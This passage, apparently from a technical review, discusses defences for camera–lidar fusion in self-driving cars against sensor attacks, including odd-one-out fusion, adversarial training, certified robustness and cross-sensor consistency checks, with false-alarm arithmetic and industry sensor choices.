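Kim and Ghosh do analyse attacks in theory, for a linear classifier. An attacker who can change each camera feature by up to $\varepsilon$ can shift the output by up to $\varepsilon(|\beta_C| + |g_C|)$. With the numbers above, the best split limits the shift from attacking either sensor to $3\varepsilon$. They conclude that adversarial training on both sensors at once can protect against single-sensor attacks just as well, if neither sensor's own information dominates.

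That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because training against joint attacks does not favor the best of the three splits in the table. An attacker who changes both sensors can shift the output by $6\varepsilon$ with any of them. The trained network might equally take the shared feature from the lidar alone, and an attack on the lidar could then shift the output by $5\varepsilon$.

### Finding the odd one out

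A network might do better if it could identify the false input and ignore it. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2021), Yang, Lin and colleagues train a small extra network to do this. It takes the features from all $k$ inputs and returns $k+1$ probabilities, one for each input being corrupted and one for all of them being clean. They create the training examples by attacking one input at a time, so the correct answer is always known.

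The fusion layer uses these probabilities as weights:

$$z_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i\, e_i(z)$$

For $i \le k$, $o_i$ is the probability that input $i$ is corrupted, and $e_i$ is a small network that fuses all the features except those from input $i$. The last term uses every input. If the odd-one-out network gives a 90% probability that the image is corrupted, 90% of the weight goes to features that exclude the image. In object detection, the network computes these probabilities separately for each position in the feature map, so the model can exclude the image around one car and still use it everywhere else.

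Yang and colleagues train only the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers, and leave the feature extractors as they were after ordinary training. On KITTI, this means training about 3% of the parameters. This takes much less computation than adversarially training the whole network and avoids most of the usual loss of accuracy on clean data.

They tested 2D detection on KITTI with three inputs: a camera image, a depth map from lidar, and a depth map calculated from a pair of stereo cameras. The table shows average precision for cars at medium difficulty:

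| Fusion method | Clean | Image attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined features, ordinary training | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Kim and Ghosh's layer, robust training | 71.4 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Gated fusion, robust training | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out fusion | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Attacked input left out | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

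The first row shows that redundancy helps little without suitable training. Two of the three inputs were clean in every attack, yet the detector found almost nothing when the lidar depth map was false. The networks in the last row were trained without the attacked input, so their scores are roughly what a perfect odd-one-out network could achieve. The actual odd-one-out network came within about five points of those scores for cars.

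Across cars, pedestrians and cyclists, odd-one-out fusion beat the best earlier robust method by 19.7 to 48.2 percentage points under attack. On EPIC-Kitchens, a set of videos of people cooking, the gain was 7.8 to 25.2 points. Accuracy was much lower there even on clean data, where the network with odd-one-out fusion recognised 31.4% of actions. Under attack it recognised 16.8 to 22.1%, while a network that simply joined the features recognised none.

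These attacks were white-box and adaptive, meaning that the attacker knew both the detector and the defence. The attacker therefore searched for perturbations that would cause wrong detections despite the odd-one-out network, which is designed to exclude the false input. This is a demanding test, but each search took only ten steps, and a longer one might have found stronger attacks. The defence also did better than the alternatives against attacks prepared on a different network and attacks aimed at the features. All the attacks were digital and altered one input at a time.

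On KITTI, the method lowered performance on clean data by 1.6 to 3.0 points, depending on the class of object, although according to the abstract it doesn't degrade clean performance. The loss is small compared with the gains under attack. On EPIC-Kitchens, accuracy on clean data rose slightly.

### Why two inputs are harder than three

The odd-one-out network can work only if the clean inputs resemble each other more than they resemble the false one. On KITTI, it correctly identified which input was corrupted, or that none was, in 93.5 to 98.2% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. On EPIC-Kitchens, it did so in only 67 to 89%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. The three KITTI inputs show nearly the same scene, while the sound of someone chopping vegetables has less in common with the picture, so a mismatch is weaker evidence of an attack.

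If a network has only two inputs, a mismatch between them doesn't show which one is false. The network could still learn to recognise an attack from one input alone if attacked features look unusual. But an attacker who knows this can search for a perturbation that leaves the features looking normal, and the attacked input no longer has to agree with two others. Yang and colleagues tested only sets of three inputs, so their results may not carry over to the many detectors that use just a camera and a lidar.

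Two of the three KITTI inputs, the image and the stereo depth map, come from cameras, so they aren't independent. A printed pattern on a real car would be visible to both stereo cameras and could corrupt both inputs. If the two false inputs agreed, the network might treat the lidar input as the false one. The experiment avoided this problem by keeping the stereo depth map clean whenever the image was attacked. Radar would be a more independent third input, at least for objects it detects reliably.

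### When adversarial training makes things worse

Most work on robust fusion uses ordinary adversarial training, without an explicit way to exclude an input. Wang and colleagues, who built the early-fusion and deep-fusion versions of YOLOv4 described earlier, retrained both on attacks against the image, the lidar data or the two together. Some of these attacks could alter the whole input, and others only the part inside the boxes around cars. They also retrained AVOD. All this training lowered accuracy on clean KITTI data:

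| Attacks used in training | Early fusion (mAP) | Deep fusion (mAP) | AVOD (cars only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.744 |
| Whole image | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.685 |
| Image, cars only | 0.441 | 0.422 | 0.709 |
| Whole lidar scan | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.653 |
| Lidar, cars only | 0.412 | 0.417 | 0.699 |
| Both sensors, everywhere | 0.424 | 0.405 | 0.672 |
| Both sensors, cars only | 0.446 | 0.428 | 0.713 |

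Performance on clean inputs could drop much more on the Waymo data, where training on whole-image attacks reduced the early-fusion version's mAP from 0.361 to 0.200.

Despite that loss, the retrained networks were often no more robust. Training on whole-image attacks made the early-fusion version more vulnerable to image attacks, except for very strong ones, which defeated every version. The deep-fusion version improved, but only against attacks on the whole image. Training on lidar attacks helped the early-fusion version when the attacker could move any lidar point. But when the attacker could move only the points on cars, which is closer to what an attacker could do on a road, the original networks were more robust than any of the retrained ones.

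Training a network against attacks on one sensor also tended to make it more vulnerable to attacks on the other. Networks trained on whole-image attacks became far more vulnerable to lidar attacks. Training on lidar attacks increased vulnerability to image attacks by less, and not at all in the deep-fusion version trained on lidar attacks against cars alone.

The linear model suggests why this happens. If training adds noise only to the camera, the error is smallest when the network takes the shared feature entirely from the lidar. The error from a noisy camera then falls to 1, but the error from noisy lidar rises to 13. The network becomes robust to a bad camera by relying more on the lidar, which an attacker can exploit.

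This doesn't explain why training on image attacks can make a network worse at resisting them. Wang and colleagues think the network overfits to an unrealistically strong attacker and its predictions become too conservative. In one of their examples, a network trained on whole-image attacks drew far too large a box around a car, even on clean data. They measured robustness by mAP under attack, so any accuracy the network lost on clean data also lowers its score. A network with a clean mAP of 0.200 can lose little to the attack and still finish below one that starts at 0.361.

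Training against attacks on both sensors together gave slightly better results. The early-fusion version became more robust than the original to attacks on the whole image or the whole scan, but the deep-fusion version remained worse than the original against image attacks. Restricting the training attacks to cars almost always worked better than attacking everything, even when the test attack covered everything.

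Adversarial training worked better on AVOD. Training on one sensor made it slightly more robust to attacks on that sensor, though still less robust to attacks on the other, and joint training greatly improved its resistance to image attacks. The harmful effects of training therefore vary between fusion networks. The training also used a fast method that generates each attack in a single step, while the test attacks took several steps, so more computationally intensive training might have done better.

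In the main tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the retrained networks. Training on whole-image attacks clearly improved performance against image attacks prepared on a different network. Testing only with these transferred attacks would have made the defence look much more effective than it was.

### Training against one kind of object

Tu and colleagues had far more success with adversarial training against the rooftop object that had fooled a camera–lidar detector in about half of attempts on the XENITH dataset. They kept a single object throughout training and improved it five times for each update to the detector, because generating a new object for every training step would have taken too long.

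They also added feature denoising to the image branch. Each denoising block averages a feature with similar features elsewhere in the image, which dilutes a disturbance confined to one place. The results on XENITH were:

| Defence | Cars hidden | Attempts with a false detection | Overall attack success | Clean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 11.8% | 49.8% | 84.6 |
| JPEG compression | 43.2% | 9.5% | 49.6% | 84.5 |
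| Adversarial training with denoising | 3.6% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 84.0 |

Adversarial training accounted for most of the improvement. On its own, it lowered the attack's overall success rate to 15.0% and reduced clean accuracy by about half a point. Image compression removes the fine detail that many digital attacks depend on, but this object had to work at many angles and distances, so it probably relied on larger patterns.

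An object with random shape and colours hid 5.1% of cars from the undefended detector. With both defences in place, the optimised object hid fewer cars than that, but it still caused false detections more often, at 7.5% compared with 4.2% for the random object without defences. Some of these false detections come from the mismatch between pixels and distant lidar points described earlier, which adversarial training doesn't correct.

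Tu and colleagues faced a narrower problem than Wang and colleagues. They trained and tested against the same kind of attack, an object of limited size on a car's roof, and the object had to work on every car instead of being adjusted to each image. Their success fits the finding that attacks restricted to cars are better for training than attacks on every pixel. They caution that the defence may not work against other kinds of attack, such as a pattern on the road.

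The main text is unclear about whether the researchers optimised a new object against each defended detector. If they reused the object that had fooled the undefended detector, an attacker who knew about the defence could probably do better than 10.8%.

### What a certified defence guarantees

Experiments like these can't rule out a better attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) say that *MMCert* is the first such defence for networks with several kinds of input.

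MMCert gives the network a small random sample of each input, such as 5 of the 108 images in a video clip and 1,000 of its 79,380 audio frames. It repeats this 100 times with new samples and returns the most common answer. An attacker who alters a few frames can influence only the samples that happen to include one of them. If input $i$ has $n_i$ elements, of which the attacker alters $r_i$ and each sample keeps $k_i$, the probability that a sample contains nothing altered is

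$$P = \prod_i \binom{n_i - r_i}{k_i} \bigg/ \binom{n_i}{k_i}$$

At worst, the attack takes a share $1-P$ of the votes from the winning class and gives it to the runner-up. Leaving out small rounding terms, the answer can't change if

$$p_A - p_B \ge 2(1-P)$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's. MMCert estimates both from the 100 votes, with a 0.1% risk of certifying an answer wrongly.

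One test used clips of actors expressing different emotions. If the attacker can alter eight images and eight audio frames, $P$ is 0.61, so the gap between the two shares must be at least 0.78. MMCert guaranteed the right answer for more than 40% of the clips. An older method, randomised ablation, which pools the images and audio frames and samples both at the same average rate, guaranteed none.

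With ten altered elements in each input, MMCert's certified accuracy also fell to zero. Certification then requires a gap of at least 0.93, but even 100 unanimous votes establish only that the winner's true share is above about 0.915, so no network could have passed, however robust it was. Taking more votes would extend the guarantee but require more computation. Certified accuracy is above 40% if the attacker can only add ten elements, and above 60% if the attacker can only delete ten.

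The other test was closer to driving. The network labelled each pixel of a KITTI image as free road or not, using the camera image and a depth image from lidar. MMCert again beat randomised ablation at every attack size tested. But each image has 465,750 pixels, and by default MMCert kept 9,000 from the camera image and 1,000 from the depth image. The gap between two shares can't exceed 1, so $P$ must be at least 0.5, and the certificate can therefore cover at most 31 altered pixels in each image.

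The car 20 m away in the earlier example is 63 pixels wide and covers about 3,300 pixels if it is 1.5 m tall, so a pattern covering 1% of it would exceed the limit. The network might still give the right answer beyond it, but the proof no longer applies. If the attacker alters only the depth image, the limit rises to about 320 pixels, because MMCert samples that image more sparsely. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend sampling less from the input that an attacker can alter more, as long as accuracy on clean data doesn't fall.

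Within its limit, the certificate covers any change an attacker makes to the chosen pixels in both images at once, even if the attacker knows everything about the network. It doesn't cover a slight change to every pixel, or a lidar scan that arrives one frame late. It applies to the label of each pixel, not to the boxes an object detector draws. Another method, COMMIT, certifies fusion systems against semantic changes, such as rotating or shifting an object, which can alter far more than 31 pixels.

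MMCert also guarantees nothing if an attacker controls a whole sensor. Every sample then contains false data from that sensor, so $P$ is zero.

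## Can disagreement between sensors reveal an attack?

Training can make a network tolerate some false data, but it doesn't enable the car to detect an attack. A consistency check is separate software that raises an alarm when two sensors' data about the scene conflict. As the section on guarantees showed, two sensors are enough to detect that one sensor's data is false, but not to identify which sensor's. The main difficulty is that working sensors also disagree, and much more often than cars are attacked.

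### From two data streams to one alarm

A check first corrects the two sensors' data to the same moment and converts them to the same coordinates.

Next, the software needs something that both sensors measure, since a pixel's colour can't be compared with a distance. It may match whole objects, or it may compare depths point by point. It turns the differences into a mismatch score $s$, and raises an alarm if

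$$s(x_C, x_L) > T$$

The threshold $T$ determines both the false-alarm rate (the share of clean frames that raise an alarm) and the detection rate (the share of attacked frames that do). Lowering $T$ increases both. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, because a check that raised an alarm in every frame would detect every attack.

An attacker who knows $T$ can also keep the disagreement just below it, as with the false camera interval in the section on guarantees. The check then limits how far the false data can differ from the other sensor's data, but doesn't reject the false data.

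### Boxes, depth maps and learned features

The simplest checks compare finished detections by pairing lidar boxes with camera boxes that overlap them enough in the image, as in late fusion. Suppose a frustum attack puts a false car at 30 m, in the same direction as a real one at 20 m. In the image, the false car's box is two thirds as wide and as tall as the real car's. If it lies inside the camera box, the overlap (shared area divided by total area) is (2/3)², or 0.44. A check that requires an overlap of 0.5 would flag the mismatch, but one that requires 0.4 would not. Some matching rules divide by the area of the smaller box instead, which makes partly hidden objects easier to match but also gives the false car a perfect overlap of 1.

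Depth maps allow a direct comparison of distances. Two cameras mounted side by side record the same point at slightly different positions in their images. This difference, the disparity, is

$$d = \frac{fB}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the cameras and $Z$ the distance to the point. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras 0.5 m apart, the disparity is 17.5 pixels at 20 m and 11.7 at 30 m. False lidar data that moved the car from 20 to 30 m would be off by almost six pixels, which is easy to detect. But moving a car from 60 to 70 m changes the disparity by only 0.8 pixels, so a one-pixel error in matching the two images could conceal a shift of 10 m.

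In *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use three sensors to produce two depth maps and examine the distribution of the disparity errors. A plain average of these errors could easily miss an attack, because a car 20 m away covers only about 3,300 of the 465,750 pixels in a KITTI image. A disparity error of six pixels over the whole car would raise the average by only 0.04 pixels.

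Checking every object separately would reveal that error, but it would also create more opportunities for false alarms. With 20 objects in view and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for each, about 2% of frames would contain at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

The third type of check compares learned features, as AION, the 2025 detector for shifted timestamps, does. The area under its detection curve was between 0.92 and 0.98. It doesn't need a physical quantity that both sensors measure, because its network learns which images and scans belong together. However, a low similarity doesn't show which object is affected or what is wrong with it. When a check compares boxes or depths, an engineer can look up the one that caused the alarm. The network is also one more model that an attacker can try to fool.

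### Liu and Park's two checks

In *Seeing is Not Always Believing*, Liu and Park (2021) studied "perception error attacks", in which false sensor data lead a car to misjudge its surroundings. Their countermeasure, LIFE, compares lidar data with images from stereo cameras. It needs no extra hardware on a car that already has both types of sensor.

One of LIFE's two consistency checks matches objects between the sensors. LIFE finds objects in the point cloud with DBSCAN, a clustering method that groups points with enough close neighbours and discards isolated points as noise. This suits lidar because DBSCAN doesn't require the number of objects in advance.

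The other check matches individual points between the left and right images and calculates their 3D positions, which the software can compare with the lidar data. This calculation depends on accurate calibration. *Secure and Reliable Deep Learning in Signal Processing* (Liu, 2021), the dissertation that also presents LIFE, assumes that the measured image positions contain errors but the calibration matrices do not. Yet Liu also mentions that attacks and mishaps can move sensors out of their calibrated positions. A slightly displaced camera could then produce mismatches all over the image, even though its pictures were genuine.

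A separate part of LIFE evaluates how reliable each sensor is. It fills the gaps between lidar points by interpolation, and uses a network called PredNet to predict the next camera image from earlier ones. If the actual image is very different from the prediction, that is evidence, independent of the lidar, that the camera is unreliable. But an attack that changes the image gradually might also change the predictions, because PredNet makes them from images the attacker has already altered.

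Liu tested LIFE on KITTI recordings, with and without digitally emulated attacks. A real attack might have side effects that make it easier or harder to detect, and these tests don't show how well LIFE's checks would handle them. LIFE also reports errors from faulty sensors, and its alarm doesn't distinguish them from attacks. This is acceptable for a driving system, which shouldn't trust a broken sensor either, but anyone investigating the alarm afterwards would have to determine the cause separately.

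Researchers at Duke University report that the frustum attack appears to evade LIFE too, though they state this more cautiously than their results for CARLO and ShadowCatcher. This is a little surprising, because stereo cameras measure the distance that the attack falsifies. The weak disparity signal at long range may partly explain it, but a good stereo check ought to detect a 10 m shift at short range.

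### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

A check that runs 10 times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If 0.1% of clean frames raise an alarm, the number of false alarms an hour is

$$10 \times 3{,}600 \times 0.001 = 36$$

or one every 100 seconds. Suppose, pessimistically, that someone attacks the car once in every 10,000 hours of driving, and that the check never misses an attack. There would still be 360,000 false alarms for every real one.

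Reducing this to one false alarm in 1,000 hours would require a rate of about 1 in 36 million frames. Public datasets are far too small to demonstrate such a rate. The 1,000 scenes in nuScenes total about 5.6 hours, or 200,000 frames at 10 a second. If an event never occurs in $n$ independent trials, its probability is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A check with no false alarms on all of nuScenes could therefore still raise one every two hours.

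The usual remedy is to raise an alarm only after the mismatch has lasted for $k$ frames in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, this would leave roughly $36{,}000 \times 0.001^k$ false alarms an hour. Requiring two frames would then reduce the rate from 36 an hour to about one every 28 hours.

But many causes of a false alarm are still there a tenth of a second later. A wet lens stays wet, and a glass shopfront may be in view for several seconds. Suppose that after a false alarm in one frame, the next frame also has one with probability $r$. If the overall rate is still 0.1%, the number of runs an hour that last at least $k$ frames is

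$$N_k = 36\,(1-r)\,r^{k-1}$$

The table compares independent errors with an invented value of $r = 0.9$, where the 36 alarms come in runs of about ten frames:

| Frames required | Extra delay | False alarms an hour, independent errors | False alarms an hour, $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 36 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 0.036 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 0.00004 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 s | practically none | 1.4 |

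If errors were independent, three frames in a row would be more than enough to limit false alarms to one in 1,000 hours. With $r = 0.9$, it would take 79 frames, or almost eight seconds. Developers therefore need long continuous recordings to measure how errors repeat, because they can't calculate the benefit of persistence from a per-frame rate alone.

The delay also leaves the car less distance in which to react. At 100 km/h, it travels 5.6 m during the extra 0.2 seconds of a three-frame rule, and 25 m during the 0.9 seconds of a ten-frame rule. The wait is longer if the check misses some of the attacked frames. Three alarms in a row take 3.7 frames on average if the check detects each attacked frame independently with 90% probability, and 14 frames if that probability is 50%.

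A false object that flickers could also avoid the alarm and still affect the car. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on sensor attacks and traces how errors pass through a vehicle's software. It notes that tracking can turn an error that appears in only some frames into a continuous one. The tracker might therefore keep the false object in place between flickers, while the alarm never finds enough mismatches in a row. Triggering the alarm on mismatches in, for example, any three of five frames makes this attack harder but allows more false alarms.

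### Disagreement without an attack

Sensors can disagree even when there is no attack. Lidar pulses can pass through a shop window and bounce off the furniture inside, while the camera records a reflection of the street. In heavy rain, drops can reflect laser pulses and create lidar points where the image shows nothing solid. The sensors also sit in different places, so a lidar on the roof may detect a pedestrian behind a parked car that blocks the camera's view. A distant car may be clear in the image but return too few laser points for the lidar detector to recognise it.

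Even in good conditions, two ordinary detectors often disagree. Suppose each misses 10% of real cars, independently of the other. The probability that exactly one of them misses a given car is then 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. With 20 cars in view, an average frame has 3.6 disagreements, and about 98% of frames have at least one. A check that raised an alarm for every unmatched box would therefore raise false alarms in almost every frame. Bicycles would cause even more of them, because PointPillars was much worse at detecting bicycles than the camera detector was.

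A practical check therefore has to allow for distance, visibility and type of object. It might raise an alarm for an unmatched car at 15 m but not at 80 m. It could also use the raw data, for example by looking for laser points where the camera detects a car, even if the lidar detector found nothing. This helps against hiding attacks that leave genuine points in the scan, but not against attacks that remove them.

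An attacker can exploit these allowances by acting where the check is most tolerant. Zhang, Luo and colleagues explain that it is difficult to create an object less than 5 m away with current lidar spoofing, but that a false moving object farther away can be enough. The prediction software may extrapolate the object's path into that of the victim's car, which then brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision.

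### Attacks that both sensors confirm

A check for disagreement works best against an attacker who ignores it, as in the naive lidar attacks that Hallyburton and colleagues tested. The physical objects described earlier are much harder to catch, because comparing the detectors' boxes shows no disagreement if both detectors miss the object.

False objects can also be consistent across sensors. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) emulated an infrared projection that creates a false camera detection and false lidar points in the same place. The attack deceived a fusion model in 85.5% of cases in a test on 400 KITTI scenes. The frustum attack had already used partial consistency in 2021 with measured success rates, so Khan's claim to provide the first quantitative evidence that malicious consistency between sensors can defeat fusion is too strong. The new attack does go further, because it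 falsifies both sensors' data and doesn't need a real car to disguise the false object.

Khan's experiment edited recorded data, so it doesn't show that an attacker could keep the two signals aligned on a moving vehicle. It also targeted a perception model rather than a dedicated consistency check. A check that compares bounding boxes would probably accept the false object if its camera and lidar boxes matched. A check that uses stereo depth might reject it, because a light pattern on a surface has the depth of that surface.

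Khan and colleagues list "the absence of defenses that account for inter-sensor consistency" as a gap in research on attacks. This also overstates the gap, because LIFE and the disparity check both date from 2021. Stronger tests of these checks would be more useful than another check tested only on attacks that aren't designed to evade it. For example, an attacker who knew LIFE's thresholds could optimise false data to fool the detector while keeping the mismatch between sensors small.

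### What should the car do after an alarm?

When two sensors disagree, the car has to respond before it knows which one is wrong, or whether either is. It therefore needs more evidence or a response that is safe whichever sensor is right.

A third sensor can provide that evidence. Radar can confirm a distance, but it has trouble detecting parked cars, which limits what we can conclude when it detects nothing. Stereo cameras can also confirm a distance at short range, but the frustum attack researchers told eeNews Europe (*attack strategy fools lidar sensors on driverless cars*) that protecting the whole vehicle would take several sets of them around it.

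Other cars may also help reveal an attack, because a laser aimed at one car is unlikely to affect the others. In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) compare a car's lidar scan with scans from its neighbours, and add a controller that avoids the estimated positions of objects. They tested this in the CARLA simulator. The method needs a neighbour that can see the same place and a way to trust the data it sends. It would also help less against a physical object that fools every car's detector in the same way.

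A detected object can be checked against what the lidar recorded earlier, without extra hardware. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a method for this called 3D-TC2. The researchers tested it on 362 frames, adding one false object to each. For false cars, 3D-TC2 had over 98% accuracy and over 91% recall with two lidar detectors, PointPillars and SECOND. The researchers compare the 98% with 94.5% for CARLO and 94% for ShadowCatcher.

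These false objects appeared in single frames, which makes them the easiest kind to catch by checking an object's history. If an attacker maintains a false object for a second, it has a history. A real pedestrian who steps out from behind a van has none, so a car that ignored every object without a history could hit someone. A missing history should lower the software's confidence in an object without deleting it.

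An object's past movement can also reveal a wrong label. PercepGuard, by Man, Muller and colleagues, uses an object's track to detect attacks that change its class. For example, an object labelled as a pedestrian that moves like a car would be suspicious. This doesn't help if the attack hides the object, since there is then no label to test.

Slowing down helps whichever sensor is wrong, because it shortens the stopping distance. With braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 64 m to stop from 100 km/h and 41 m from 80 km/h, not counting reaction time. Slowing gently also gives the check more frames before the car reaches whatever is there. The car can reserve hard braking for an object that persists or that a third sensor confirms. If it is stopped at a junction, it can wait another second, which would add little delay and help protect against a road patch that hides pedestrians in front of it.

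Even gentle slowing is impractical if it happens every 100 seconds. Attackers could also cause it deliberately if crude false lidar points set off a consistency alarm, even if they could not make the car detect a false object.

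## How far do these experiments apply to vehicles on the road?

None of the experiments described so far attacked the fused perception of a commercial self-driving car. The closest was the road test by Zhu and colleagues, which used a research vehicle with a human driver. Most of the others fed altered recordings to publicly available detectors. Two recent reviews measure how common this limitation is, and they reach rather different conclusions about fusion.

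### Two reviews of the same gap

Khan and colleagues began with 124 papers and kept 48, published between 2019 and 2025. In 41 of the 48, the attack alters sensor input before any software processes it. In seven the attack targets the processing itself, and in six it targets the fusion stage, with some studies counted more than once. Elsewhere the review counts seven studies of fused systems, which matches its table. Two of those seven concern the vehicle's estimate of its own position, and the other five, by Cao, Tu, Hallyburton, Cheng, Zhu and their colleagues, concern object detection. Five is an undercount, since the 48 don't include the image attacks on AVOD or the timestamp attacks described earlier.

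The table marks 16 studies as proposing fusion as a defence. The text gives the same number but also describes these studies as introducing defences designed for multi-sensor threats, which is a much stronger claim. Fourteen of the 16 attack a single sensor, so most did not set out to attack a fused system. The text also says that about 75% of studies offer no defence or only a narrow one, although the other 32 of the 48 make up 67%. These numbers fit well with the complaint that researchers recommend fusion without testing it. Khan and colleagues blame the field's false assumption that redundancy makes fusion secure.

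Zhang, Luo and colleagues are more favourable to fusion, concluding from 121 papers that it makes single-sensor attacks considerably harder, because a camera may still detect an object that an attacker has erased from the lidar data. But they found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with fusion. Their conclusion therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how errors spread through a vehicle's software.

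Both views fit the experiments. Crude lidar attacks that took no account of the camera almost always failed against three of the fusion detectors, while attacks designed for fusion systems often succeeded. Published results probably overstate how often attacks succeed, because a paper about an attack that fusion stopped is harder to publish.

Only 15 of the 48 studies in the first review include any real-world test. Khan and colleagues also found no study of attacks that degrade perception gradually, for example by corrupting a lidar's calibration. This omission matters more on the road than in a laboratory because a commercial vehicle stays in service for years.

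### One phantom pedestrian

Khan and colleagues illustrate the danger with their own attack, which combines an infrared pattern for the camera with false lidar points. They demonstrated it entirely digitally, by cutting real pedestrians out of KITTI images, pasting them into other scenes and adding artificial clusters of lidar points at the matching positions. They give no success rate and present only one result, in which the detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

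They also don't claim that the attack is physically feasible under all conditions. A projected pattern weakens with distance and can overload the camera's sensor, and automotive cameras filter out much infrared light.

The choice of detector is a bigger problem. Khan and colleagues call it a "PointPillars fusion model", but PointPillars processes only lidar data, as they indicate in their background section. Unless they modified the detector, the pasted pedestrian had no effect on the result, and the experiment shows only that realistic false points can fool a lidar detector. Their separate test on 400 scenes, covered in the previous section, is better evidence for this kind of attack, though it also used edited recordings.

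### More sensors, and more time to look

A deployed robotaxi carries many more sensors than the cars that recorded the research datasets. Waymo (2024) lists the sensors on its sixth-generation system, which compare with the dataset cars as follows:

| Vehicle | Cameras | Lidars | Radars |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI recording car | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| nuScenes recording cars | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Waymo, sixth generation | 13 | 4 | 6 |

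The company's previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, according to Electrek, so the trend at Waymo is towards fewer sensors.

Extra lidars make some attacks harder. A laser aimed at one lidar may leave the others unaffected, and two lidars that cover the same spot both measure its distance, so the software can compare them directly. If three covered it, the software could reject a false measurement that disagreed with the other two. Waymo says its sensors' views overlap, but this doesn't mean three lidars cover every place where an attacker might put a false car. A second lidar also makes it harder to design an object like the altered traffic cone, because the same shape has to work against lidars at two different angles.

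Extra cameras help less against a printed pattern, because every camera with a view of the pattern records it, and attackers already optimise patterns over a range of viewpoints.

Longer sensor range gives the car more time. Waymo says its sensors cover up to 500 m, which takes 18 seconds to drive at 100 km/h. The car should then have many chances to detect a pedestrian before a road patch takes effect, provided its tracking software retains the detection.

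### Software that the experiments left out

Tracking can also help the attacker. Suppose an attack hides a parked car in 90% of frames, independently in each frame. During an 18-second approach at ten frames a second, the detector would still find the car in about 18 of the 180 frames. But if the tracker needs three detections in a row before it accepts an object, it would accept the car in only about 15% of approaches. A tracker that had accepted the car before the attack took effect would do much better.

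Zhang, Luo and colleagues give examples from Baidu's Apollo, whose software includes safeguards that simplified research versions leave out. One published attack relies on small errors in detecting a parked car to make the software predict that the car is about to move. Apollo smooths the recorded paths of objects and may make no prediction for an object that is hardly moving, so the errors might not lead to that false prediction.

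They also show how later software can make an error worse. In a nuScenes recording, they changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's old track and started a new one with no history, so the prediction software temporarily had no forecast for the car, even though the detector still found it in every frame. This was a single demonstration with research software, with BEVFusion as the detector, and they say the effect depends on the tracker.

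Maps help with fixed objects. If a car has a map of the traffic signs, hiding a sign from the camera may have no effect. But a map can't list the pedestrians and parked cars that most attacks on fused perception are designed to hide.

Many of the systems attacked are also several years old, including the Apollo releases and the detectors in the 2026 traffic-cone study. Newer systems may be more robust, although newer lidar-only detectors were not more robust than older ones.

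The secrecy of a vehicle's detector is probably the biggest obstacle to attacks that need gradients. Robotaxis aren't normally for sale, so an attacker can't easily buy one to reverse-engineer, and an attack prepared on a substitute detector would probably work less often. Secrecy does much less to stop the frustum attack, which doesn't need the detector's internals.

The mechanisms behind the attacks, such as false camera features outweighing clean lidar ones, don't depend on old software or a small number of sensors. An extra sensor or a better tracker can make them harder to exploit, but how much harder is unknown for any commercial car.

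These comparisons also assume that the vehicle has separate stages for detection, tracking, prediction and planning. Zhang, Luo and colleagues excluded systems in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving actions, as well as those built on large general-purpose models. Mathews (2025) reported in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* that Waymo was already trying out such a model. Results for separate object detectors may not carry over to these designs.

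### Waymo's sensors and Tesla's cameras

Companies disagree about which sensors a self-driving car needs. Waymo (2026), announcing the start of driverless operation with its sixth-generation system, describes cameras, lidar and radar as one unified system. Lidar and radar back up the cameras when bad weather limits their view, and short-range lidars add accurate distances to camera images. Waymo also says it uses machine-learned models to get the most information from each sensor, but it doesn't explain how the system chooses between conflicting sensor readings.

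Tesla, by contrast, announced in May 2021 that new cars would drop radar and rely on cameras and neural networks, according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. The article, based on a Washington Post report, says that several engineers had warned against the change. It also says that Tesla was installing a new version of the radar two years later, though its presence doesn't show that the driving software uses it.

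In August 2025, Uber's chief executive said that all of the company's partners used cameras, radar and lidar together. He thought this was the right approach but said he could be proven wrong. Musk replied that lidar and radar make cars less safe because they can conflict with cameras. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked, as quoted by Teslarati. He added that such conflicts were why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways, and that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety.

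Futurism replied that the highway claim was untrue, because Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel and no paying passengers. By February 2026, Waymo listed "an expanding network of freeways" among the places it had driven autonomously. Conflicts between sensors evidently didn't make highway service impossible, whatever had delayed it. Electrek (2025) repeated the report that Musk had overruled engineers who wanted to keep radar. That report is relevant to how Tesla decided to drop radar, but it doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

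Earlier that month, Mathews reported that Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard engineering, considered lidar and radar important to safety "under all conditions".

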